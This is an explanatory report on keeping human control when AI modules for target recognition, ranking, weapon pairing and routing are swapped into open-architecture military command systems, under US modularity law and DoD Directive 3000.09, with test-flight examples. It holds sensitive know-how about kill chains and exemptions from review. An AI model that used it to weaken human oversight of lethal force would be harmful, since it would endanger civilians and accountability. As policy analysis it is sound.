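# Human control when AI modules are swapped into open-architecture military command systems

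## What is an open-architecture command system, and what counts as human control of it?

A command system is the software and networks that commanders use to see a situation, make decisions, and direct forces and weapons. A current American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It displays operations on a digital map, and every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations, usually for one region) uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

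A command system has an open architecture when its parts are replaceable and connect through published interfaces, so that an army can replace one company's target-recognition software with another's. US policy favours building systems this way, and also requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. A new part can fit every interface and still change what the people in charge know or how long they have to act.

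### From detection to strike

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Accounts differ on the number of steps, but seven are enough to follow one hypothetical case.

A surveillance drone's infrared camera picks up a warm engine under trees near a village, and a ground radar picks up movement in the same spot. Software merges the two reports into one track on the map, which completes detection. For identification, an image classifier labels the track a rocket launcher with a confidence of 0.87. The system then ranks the track above eleven others, since a launcher could fire on the brigade within minutes. It pairs the track with an armed drone because artillery shells would land too close to the houses. An officer studies the proposal and approves or refuses it. If the officer approves, engagement begins, and the drone flies its route and strikes. The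 last step is assessment, when new images show whether the launcher is out of action and whether the strike hurt anybody else.

Much of the legal and moral responsibility rests on approval. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual with procedures for identifying and approving targets, which warns that carelessness in this work can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Yet the officer in the example sees only the product of four earlier steps, not the launcher itself. If the classifier mistook a farm truck for a launcher, the ranking and pairing will be sound but applied to the wrong object.

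AI is already used in those earlier steps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the war in Iran, where AI automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before and after anyone aims a weapon. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself apply force. David Deptula, a retired general who planned attacks for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear at the extremes, but much less so when an officer has twenty seconds to decide on a single proposal and no independent view of the target.

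### A command post with six slots

Suppose the launcher appears on the screens of an invented brigade command post with six slots for AI software.

| Slot | Job | Steps it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Merges camera, radar and other reports into single tracks | Detect, assess |
| Target recognition | Labels each track and attaches a confidence | Identify, assess |
| Threat ranking | Orders the tracks by danger and urgency | Rank |
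| Weapon pairing | Proposes a weapon for each target | Pair |
| Route planning | Plots paths for drones and vehicles | Engage |
| Text assistant | Summarises the situation, answers staff questions, drafts orders | Mainly approve |

Three vendors, A, B and C, offer software for each of the six slots, and they can be different firms for different slots. The brigade can assemble 3⁶ = 729 different command posts from the same plan. Replacing the software in one slot can turn any of these into one of twelve others. If every vendor offers both an older and a newer version, the total rises to 6⁶ = 46,656 command posts, all of which look the same on an organisation chart.

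### Closed and open systems

In a closed version of this command post, one contractor supplies all six pieces of software and owns every connection between them. An army that wants better target recognition must accept that contractor's price and schedule. The one advantage is that a single company knows how the pieces fit together and is responsible when they don't.

An open version consists of modules, each of which does one job and connects to the rest of the system only through a defined interface. An interface is the agreed format and rules by which two modules exchange data and commands. The interface between recognition and ranking, for example, might require a track number, a label from a fixed list, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a time. Any recognition module that sends those four items in the right form will fit. A swap replaces a module, or one version of it, with another that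 uses the same interface.

The Pentagon calls this policy the modular open systems approach, or MOSA, and US law requires it of major weapons programmes. The Department of Defense's *Modular Open Systems Approach* describes severable modules that independent vendors can compete to supply, with interfaces that follow accepted standards. The intended benefits are more competition, faster replacement of old technology, more innovation, lower costs and easier data exchange between systems. AI has strengthened the motive for this policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to speed up the purchase of advanced AI models from several vendors.

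In *Digital Modularity*, Swanson (2024), writing as the Army's senior official for data and software engineering, traces modularity to 1798, when the Army ordered 10,000 muskets with interchangeable parts from Eli Whitney. She also compares it to a house with standard electrical outlets, where the owner can replace an appliance without rewiring. Both comparisons explain the appeal of modularity, but AI modules are harder to check than musket parts. An inspector can learn most of what matters about a musket part with a gauge. A conformance test checks only that an AI module obeys the interface standard, much as an oven's plug can fit the outlet even if the oven doesn't hold its temperature. For example, two recognition modules can both pass the test even if, when they report a confidence of 0.87, one is correct 87% of the time and the other 70%.

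Swanson distinguishes interoperable systems, which exchange information and use it, from interchangeable ones, which canFully replace each other, a much stricter requirement. She adds that many products have proprietary, tightly coupled workings behind their open connections, so they cannot replace one another. Her remedy is the reference architecture, which in defence programmes is a government-owned template that specifies which modules a kind of system has and how they connect.

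When the system is opened, a company or government office called the integrator takes over the single contractor's job of making everything work together. That job is harder when the command post depends on things outside the brigade's authority. The surveillance drone may belong to the air force and the radar to an ally, each with its own managers and update schedule. Separately managed systems that together do what none does alone are called a system of systems. In this example, nobody in the brigade can veto a change to the ally's radar software.

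### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard for human control comes from DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under this policy, a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, observes in the commentary *NOTEWORTHY* that the revision kept this language. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult.

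That wording does not require a person in every decision, though senior officers have publicly said otherwise. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray of Army Futures Command made a similar statement two months later. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington research institute, responded that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a rule. The directive sorts weapons by whether they can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and it requires top officials to approve some of them but bans none. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters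 the same.

People often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop one. The terms describe how a force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

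There is no formal definition of how much human judgment is appropriate. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016 on the grounds that the right amount depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since an officer has no time to approve each interception when a ship is under missile attack, but there usually is time to review a strike beside a village. However, the vagueness also means that an outsider cannot tell when the level of judgment has stopped being appropriate. For example, a new pairing module could cut an officer's review from two minutes to thirty seconds without crossing any defined limit.

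The clauses around the phrase are more exact, and an inspector could check most of what they require. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise stop or ask for operator input. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, receive clear feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a threat-ranking module in a command post.

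### Meaningful human control

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The campaign group Article 36 gave this debate the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required of engineers.

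Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory of human control. They first argue that a person can be in the loop without being in control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, controls very little. They then borrow an idea from the philosophy of free will, that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly their own. They adapt these two requirements into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

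Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. The test for facts comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and is about what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose an officer relies on a module to learn whether children are at a target.

- If children were there, the module would report children.
- If no children were there, the module would not report them.

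Both statements have to hold across a wide range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A recognition module that learned to identify rocket launchers from desert photographs could have the same flaw, and testing it on more desert photographs would not reveal the problem. Tracking does not require perfection, and probabilistic systems can qualify, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

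The test for reasons works the same way. If the commander decides that no target within 300 metres of the village justifies the risk, the system's proposals have to change accordingly. The reasons may also be those of people further removed from the operation, such as designers or legislators.

Tracing requires at least one human who helped to design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intent. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine. As a result, no one meets both conditions. This is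 usually called a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

An open architecture makes that failure more likely. Vendor B knows how recognition module B works, but the officer with authority over the strike may never have met anyone from vendor B and was working with module A last month.

Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether it needs a person at the moment of attack. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argues that careful targeting procedures beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance in time and space, but doubt that procedures alone secure it, because a commander can follow every rule and still not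 understand what the weapon will do. They also distinguish control from lawfulness. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the intended illegal result, commits a crime but still has meaningful control of the weapon.

On this reading, neither standard requires a person to approve every shot, so the two are closer on that point than their supporters tend to suggest. They differ over the person's state of mind. The American standard requires a design that leaves room for judgment, while the philosophical account requires that some actual person understand the system and accept responsibility for it. The philosophical requirement is harder to meet, and a system can stop meeting it after a module is swapped even if the design stays the same. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control.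 Just Security considers that term just as ambiguous as the American one, which is true when it is used only as a slogan. The tracking and tracing conditions give it more content, but still nothing that an inspector could measure after a software update.

### Four parts of control

For that purpose, it helps to divide control into four parts. This working scheme is the report's own, based on both standards, and no law or directive prescribes it.

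1. The person understands the system.
2. The person can intervene in time.
3. The person has set the system's limits.
4. Others can identify the person afterwards.

An examiner can test the approving officer's understanding by asking what the recognition module tends to confuse with a rocket launcher, and how often, then comparing the answer with the module's test record. An officer who gives module A's weaknesses when module B is running fails the test, even if the answer would have been correct before the swap.

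Intervention needs a stopwatch. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", and corrective action has to arrive before the weapon does:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} < t_{\text{window}}$$

Suppose the officer needs 15 seconds to notice a civilian car near the launcher, 30 to decide, and 5 to send the recall order. If the armed drone flies for 90 seconds after approval, the officer has time to call off the strike. If the brigade then swaps in a route planner that shortens the flight to 40 seconds, the officer no longer has time, even though the new module is better by every measure a buyer would use.

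Limits cover the area, the period and the kind of target, and the way to test them is to present the system with a case just outside them. It is difficult to write limits that keep their meaning when the situation changes. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Whether the drones may hunt them one by one depends on what the commander meant by "formation" and on how the software interprets it. Two vendors could build different interpretations into modules that have the same interface.

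A tester can check identification from records by picking a past strike from the log and asking who approved it, who accepted the version of each module then running, and who set the limits. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, keep its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Identification is the easiest of the four to satisfy on paper, because a signature is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the underlying knowledge and capacity may be unfair and hard to uphold in court. If the officer identified in the log did not understand the new module and had no time to stop it, nobody was in control, even though investigators can name someone.

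## What do US modularity rules require, and how is an AI module swapped?

Congress made modularity a legal duty because it thought the Pentagon bought equipment too slowly. During work on the 2016 defence act, the House Armed Services Committee complained that the acquisition system was "not sufficiently agile to support warfighter demands", according to the Department of Defense's guidebook *Implementing a Modular Open Systems Approach in Department of Defense Programs* (2025). The first version of the current rule followed in December 2016. The rule is now section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. It lists four purposes for modularity (incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability) but does not include safety or human control.

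### The duty and its limits

The 2016 rule covered major defence acquisition programmes, the Pentagon's largest purchases, if they passed one of two formal decision points, Milestone A or Milestone B, after 1 January 2019. A programme may start maturing its technology after Milestone A and start full engineering development after Milestone B. In January 2021 Congress extended the requirement to all other defence acquisition programmes. This matters for AI because an armed service can buy a recognition or ranking module without opening a major programme.

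Both duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and major programmes face a stricter check. Under section 4402 of Title 10, the official who decides on Milestone B must state in writing that the programme has clearly defined interfaces and has arranged the intellectual property rights to use them, or that a modular approach is not practicable. That section requires no such statement for smaller programmes. The guidebook is inconsistent about the fastest purchases. One passage requires managers to apply the approach on every purchasing route, while another describes it as not formally required for urgent needs or rapid prototypes.

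The 2021 act also ordered regulations that bear much more directly on the use of force. The officer in charge of each weapon programme must identify its modules, the information they should exchange, "such as tracking and targeting data", and the purpose of the exchange (Congress's example is fire control). The officer must also set a default configuration of which modules should communicate with each other, including modules in other weapons. One aim is to help the Pentagon "generate diverse and recomposable kill chains". A brigade could then find the rocket launcher with a satellite instead of the infrared drone, or strike it with a ship's missile, without ordering a new system.

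Congress even looked for ways to do without common standards. It ordered at least three demonstrations of software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that translates between systems with incompatible formats. Teams had limited time and money to assemble new kill chains from sensors, weapons and command systems that belonged to several services and had never worked together. Under the notes to section 4401 in the U.S. Code, evaluators had to assess whether the communications were good enough for military missions, whether translation reduced performance, whether common standards were still necessary, and how the technology could improve cybersecurity. The notes do not require them to assess whether an officer could still follow what the assembled chain was doing.

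In December 2024 the secretaries of the military departments updated a joint memorandum to senior acquisition officials on modularity in weapon systems. It highlighted five "pillars", which the February 2025 guidebook explains in detail. Under these pillars, a programme office should set up contracts, plans and test methods that support modularity, divide the system into modules, designate the interfaces between them, choose open standards for those interfaces, and certify that the result conforms.

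A year later Congress loosened its rule on standards. Section 4403 had required the military departments to use commercial or other widely supported standards in their major interfaces as far as possible. The current text of the U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces* instead requires interfaces that are adequately defined and come with the documents another company needs to fit its own module. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* had similarly proposed non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces without requiring a particular standard. This suits AI, because the technology may change faster than a committee can agree on a standard. But two programmes can each have a different well-documented interface, so a module that fits one command post may need an adapter for another.

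Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, calls the new definition stronger but says the act does not require modularity across programmes. The general duty from 2021 does remain in section 4401, with its qualification about what is practicable. Further changes are possible because the House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* contains a section on the modularity requirement and technical data rights.

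### What the programme office must verify

The legal definition of a modular open systems approach includes a verification clause, which applies to interfaces. The programme office must verify that the relevant interfaces either follow widely supported standards, where suitable ones exist, or come with three kinds of documentation. For the brigade's recognition module, these might be:

- a machine-readable rule for how modules pass values to each other (confidence is a number between 0 and 1)
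- a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing ones (positions use the same coordinates as the artillery network)
- a description of what each field means (the time is the moment the camera took the image)

The description of meaning can prevent serious accidents. Suppose vendor A's module fills the time field with the moment the camera took the image, while vendor B's uses the moment its software finished the analysis, 20 seconds later. Both send a valid time. If a truck is travelling at 15 metres per second, the command post will misplace it by 300 metres after the swap, even if vendor B's module recognises vehicles better than vendor A's did. Proper documentation would reveal the mismatch before anyone deployed the new module.

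Most of the guidebook's eight criteria for certifying conformance concern structure. For example, developers have to show that modules are self-contained, that interfaces trace back to requirements, and that the chosen standards are properly implemented. Performance comes up in two places, which require modules to be severable in accordance with operational and performance requirements, and vendors' products to be interchangeable "without negatively impacting performance". Each programme chooses its own measure of performance. For a recognition module, it could be the share of launchers found, the number of false alarms, or the time an officer needs to check a label. A swap can improve one of these while making another worse.

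A programme office can write more than the minimum into an interface. The guidebook recommends that interface documents record a module's behaviour and timing at its boundary. For example, the brigade could require every recognition module to answer within two seconds and to report "unknown" whenever its confidence falls below 0.6. These rules would help the officer, and a tester could check both automatically. But no rule at the boundary can guarantee that the module recognises trucks, because only the module's answer crosses the boundary. To check that answer, the tester needs images of known vehicles.

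The guidebook's glossary defines an interface more broadly, to include connections "between persons and systems". Under that definition, the screen where the officer reviews a proposed strike is also an interface, and a new pairing module that words its proposals differently changes that interface. However, the conformance criteria apply only to interfaces between parts of the system. Neither section 4401 nor the guidebook sets requirements specific to AI or to human control over the use of force.

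The glossary defines interchangeability as strictly as Swanson does, requiring equal performance and durability. An army usually swaps an AI module because the new one performs differently, so the two are not interchangeable in this sense even when both fit the same slot.

The guidebook also assumes that faults stay where they start, so when a module fails, the system should lose only the service that module provided. If the brigade's text assistant crashes, for example, the officers can still read the map. But the assumption fails if the recognition module mislabels a truck and keeps running, since the system then has no failure to isolate.

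The Pentagon has separate rules for testing and evaluation, and Directive 3000.09 adds its own for weapons. An AI module must still pass any tests they require. But a programme office can comply fully with the modularity rules without asking how a new module affects the person in charge.

### How the brigade would replace its recognition module

A swap that follows the guidebook would go roughly like this:

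1. The programme office defines the slot's job and its boundary, and makes somebody responsible for the interface.
2. It secures rights to the interface data and puts the documentation in a government repository. Vendor B gets access, but may not pass the material on without authorisation.
3. Vendor B builds its module to fit, and the developers verify that it conforms to the interface standard, often with a checklist.
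4. Engineers connect module B to the other five modules and test them together.
5. The office records which version is now part of the system.

The law is most detailed on documentation, rights and interfaces. It largely leaves the combined test to the programme, though that test is the most likely to show if officers get more false alarms or have less time to decide after a swap.

The combined test is also necessary because many standards contain options and default settings. The guidebook warns that two products can follow the same standard and still fail to work together because their makers chose different ones. Its remedy is a profile, a document that limits the permitted choices.

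### Two autonomy packages in one flight

The Air Force has tried the approach on aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics and Anduril won contracts for the first batch in 2024, and DefenseScoop reports that their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, began flight tests in August and October 2025, respectively. Separate contracts cover the mission autonomy software, which decides how the aircraft carries out its task.

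The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) makes this separation possible by specifying how mission software connects to an aircraft. The manufacturer supplies the airframe and flight control system. The mission software exchanges data with the aircraft's other systems through A-GRA and gives commands that the flight controls carry out. In principle, a company can write mission software without designing an aircraft, and the Air Force can change the software without buying a new aircraft.

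The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced two pairings in February 2026: Collins Aerospace, part of the defence company RTX, with General Atomics, and Shield AI with Anduril. Anduril's own mission software added a third pairing later that month.

| Aircraft | Aircraft maker | Mission software | Software maker |
|---|---|---|---|
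| YFQ-42A | General Atomics | Sidekick | Collins Aerospace |
| YFQ-44A | Anduril | Hivemind | Shield AI |
| YFQ-44A | Anduril | Lattice | Anduril |

General Atomics and Collins flew first. UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that they connected Sidekick to the YFQ-42A's flight control system through A-GRA and switched on an autonomy mode for the aircraft's first semi-autonomous mission, which involved an operator on the ground. The flight lasted four hours, according to Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*.

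Anduril then flew two software packages on one aircraft in a single flight. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind became active and worked through a series of test cards, each a written instruction for one part of a flight test. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* adds that the aircraft switched from one package to the other in midair before returning to land, and that both packages completed their tests.

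Shield AI said on 13 February that it expected to begin flight tests on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, and ASDNews carried Anduril's report of the flight on 26 February. The thirteen days between these announcements don't show how long the work took. DefenseScoop cites an Aviation Week report that Collins and Shield AI had won their contracts the year before, so the engineers had probably been at work for months.

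Still, the flight is good evidence that the interface works. Two companies' software could fly the same aircraft through A-GRA, and control could pass from one to the other in flight. The tests were also more demanding than a check of basic flight stability. Calibre Defence describes the test cards as mission manoeuvres and logic that represent how the Air Force may use the aircraft in future.

The flight was easier than a wartime swap would be, because engineers had already prepared both packages for this aircraft. An air force replacing a faulty package during a war might have to install software that had never flown on that aircraft, with much less time to prepare.

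The February announcements also covered only three of the six possible combinations of these packages and aircraft. The Air Force said the work would prove the architecture across different airframes. Flying different software on each aircraft is weaker evidence for that than flying the same software on both. If Sidekick also flew the YFQ-44A and Hivemind the YFQ-42A, testers could separate problems in the software from problems in its connection to a particular aircraft.

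According to Calibre Defence, the next phase of the YFQ-44A's testing includes flights with several aircraft and with crewed fighters. A swap would matter most to the people involved in these more demanding tests, because a fighter pilot has to predict what an uncrewed partner will do. Two packages can complete the same test card in different ways. If one breaks left to avoid a threat and the other breaks right, both may pass, but a pilot who has trained with the first could turn into the path of the second. Completing a test card also does little to show whether an operator could have stopped the aircraft in time.

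### The push for speed

The Air Force presented its work on A-GRA as an example of a new approach to buying that prioritizes speed and software. The White House took a similar approach to AI across national security in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which calls for buying from several vendors. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the head of the Pentagon) and the heads of intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures. The purpose is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to people in national security.

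Officials also had 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models for missions that several agencies share. If these exchanges work as intended, an agency could adopt a model that another agency already uses instead of buying its own. The brigade's text assistant, for example, might begin as a tool for intelligence analysts. Reusing it would save time, but the analysts' experience with it would not show how it behaves when it drafts orders in combat.

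The memorandum calls for rigorous testing to assure the interoperability, confidentiality, integrity, reliability and availability of AI systems, and does not treat speed as a reason to skip it. It also requires adopted AI to be robust, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. A robustness test could catch a recognition module that would pass a conformance test but works only in the desert.

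The faster purchasing procedures could be ready before the new standard methods for testing and validating AI. Defence and intelligence officials had the same 120 days to submit the methods, but two White House officials must review them before any publication. If the procedures come first, a programme manager can wait for the new methods or rely on older ones. Waiting will be hard to justify, because the policy is to make frontier models widely available "without delay". The White House also wants a test range for national security AI, but the range depends on money from Congress.

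NSPM-11 does not specify when a swap requires a new test. The methods it orders must cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, which could include later versions. It also forbids vendors from making material changes to a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. However, it does not specify what the government must check before approving a change, or whether the officer who uses the module must be told about it.

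Congress has been moving in the same direction, though more cautiously. In its summary, the Senate committee proposed an alternative route for testing software programmes. According to Field, the final act makes certain software programmes and fast-moving capabilities eligible for alternative pathways but does not guarantee them access.

### Competition and the cost of integration

The first argument for modularity is that it gives the government bargaining power. The Naval Air Systems Command developed a tool to find parts of a system that will need frequent upgrades and whose interfaces belong to a single vendor. AI modules are obvious candidates because better models appear so often. A sole supplier can charge high prices, and the guidebook warns that its product may be worse than what others sell. A government that owns the interface can invite competitors to supply a replacement and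 can recover more easily if a supplier goes out of business.

Modularity can also speed up repairs, because engineers can apply a security patch to one module without rebuilding the rest. This matters for human control too. Suppose the brigade discovers that its recognition module often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. In a closed system, the commander might have to either keep using the faulty module or give up automatic recognition until the contractor fixes it. With an open interface, the commander may be able to install another vendor's module. Testers can also run both modules on the same recorded images to see where they disagree, which is much harder when recognition can't be separated from the rest of the system.

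Despite these advantages, the government now has to do, or pay an integrator to do, the testing that a closed system's contractor would include in its price. Congress recognised this when it wrote the rules. Section 4403 requires the military departments to provide enough systems engineers, budget for systems integration, and train the staff who write requirements and buy equipment. Section 4402 also requires a major programme to describe how it will integrate its parts and track their versions.

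The guidebook warns that modular software brings more responsibility for managing versions, that the difficulties grow with the number of companies involved, and that more modularity can raise the price or reduce technical performance. The warning most relevant to AI concerns commercial products, which change rapidly and on their makers' schedules. Adapting one to a military system can require extensive regression testing (repeating earlier tests to check whether anything has broken) and even recertification of the whole platform. The guidebook says this could cancel out the expected benefits of modularity. NSPM-11 favours such products, directing agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can.

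A simple calculation shows how speed affects the balance. If competition saves the army *S* dollars a year on a module, and each swap costs *I* dollars to integrate and retest, then the yearly gain from *n* swaps is

$$G = S - nI$$

If competition saves the army \$2 million a year and each swap costs \$300,000, six swaps a year leave it \$200,000 ahead. Swapping in a new version every month loses it \$1.6 million a year. Better performance may justify that loss, but competition would no longer be saving the army money overall.

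A programme that wants both frequent swaps and savings has to make each swap cheaper. The guidebook recommends automated testing, which can rerun thousands of recorded cases overnight whenever a vendor delivers a new version. This is a sensible way to check recognition or route planning, but it is less useful for checking whether an officer understands the new module and can still stop a strike in time. That requires a test with officers, who take as long to train for the twelfth version as for the first. An office short of time and money will be tempted to skip the test with officers, and could do so without failing any of the guidebook's eight conformance criteria.

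## When does a swapped module need new approval under Directive 3000.09?

Most swaps in the brigade's command post would not need new approval from senior Pentagon officials, because an officer still selects each target. DoD Directive 3000.09 requires that approval when a swap lets a weapon select its own targets, unless an exemption applies. A swap that substantially changes an already approved autonomous weapon also needs new approval, but the directive does not define how much change is substantial.

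### Which text is in force

The 2023 text still applies, even though the White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed on 3 September 2026. A new version would have to cancel it, as the 2023 version cancelled its 2012 predecessor on its first page. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement.

The senior review is separate from two other checks that people call "review". A legal review assesses whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, and testing establishes what the weapon can do. The senior review draws on evidence from both to assess whether the weapon satisfies Pentagon policy on autonomy.

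### What the directive covers

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the directive excludes cyber capabilities because other policies already governed them.

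The directive applies to whole weapon systems, and none of its clauses deals with a module on its own. A programme office therefore has to decide which weapon system a module belongs to before it can work out whether a swap needs approval. A recognition module aboard an armed drone clearly belongs to a weapon system, but this is less clear when the same module runs on a server in the command post. The examples below assume that the Army treats the brigade's armed drone, and the modules that find and assign its targets, as a single weapon system.

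A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated counts as autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, choosing when to fire, and guiding the weapon in its last seconds. The brigade's drone is therefore semi-autonomous as long as the officer selects the launcher as the target, even though four modules had completed most of the steps before the officer saw it.

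An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any T-72" does not count as one because a model of tank is a class of target.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by how the military intends to use it. A drone whose software could select its own targets, but which the Army plans to use only against targets an officer has selected, arguably fits both definitions.

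### Four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously. The brigade's drone is one of these.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend an inhabited base, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles.
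3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only equipment.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

An exempt weapon must still meet the rest of the directive, including its rules on testing, legal review and design for human judgment. The exemption only means that the Pentagon's top officials don't have to approve it.

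A weapon can lose the second or third exemption after a swap even if the new module adds no new mode. Both exemptions require an operator who can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Suppose a base's missile defence gives its operator eight seconds to cancel an interception, and a new module fires after two seconds. If the operator needs five seconds to notice a friendly aircraft and react, the weapon arguably no longer qualifies as supervised. The directive sets no minimum time, so someone would have to measure the operator's reaction time to discover that the exemption no longer applied.

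### Two rounds of approval

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Each round has seven checks, which cover the following subjects.

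| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls and the training allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps to them, or the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
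| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards exist, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | A plan exists | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI ethics | A plan exists | Deployment and use will follow the Pentagon's principles |
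| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The first round mostly covers a design, and the second covers evidence about a finished weapon. A later swap can make that evidence out of date. If officers showed that they could exercise judgment with recognition module A, that is only weak evidence that they could do so with module B.

Fielding includes placing a prototype in operational use, so a programme cannot avoid the second round by choosing a faster purchasing route. The definition of formal development suits software less well. Formal development begins at Milestone B for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. A vendor may retrain a recognition module over a weekend without passing either point, so it is unclear when the first round should take place.

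In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in these reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. But the waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design for human judgment still apply.

### When is a change substantial?

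An autonomous weapon that has passed both rounds can change a good deal before it needs them again. Paragraph 1.2.c requires a new review if the modified weapon differs enough in at least one of five respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where the military intends to use it
- the targets it is meant to attack
- the countermeasures that the military expects from an enemy

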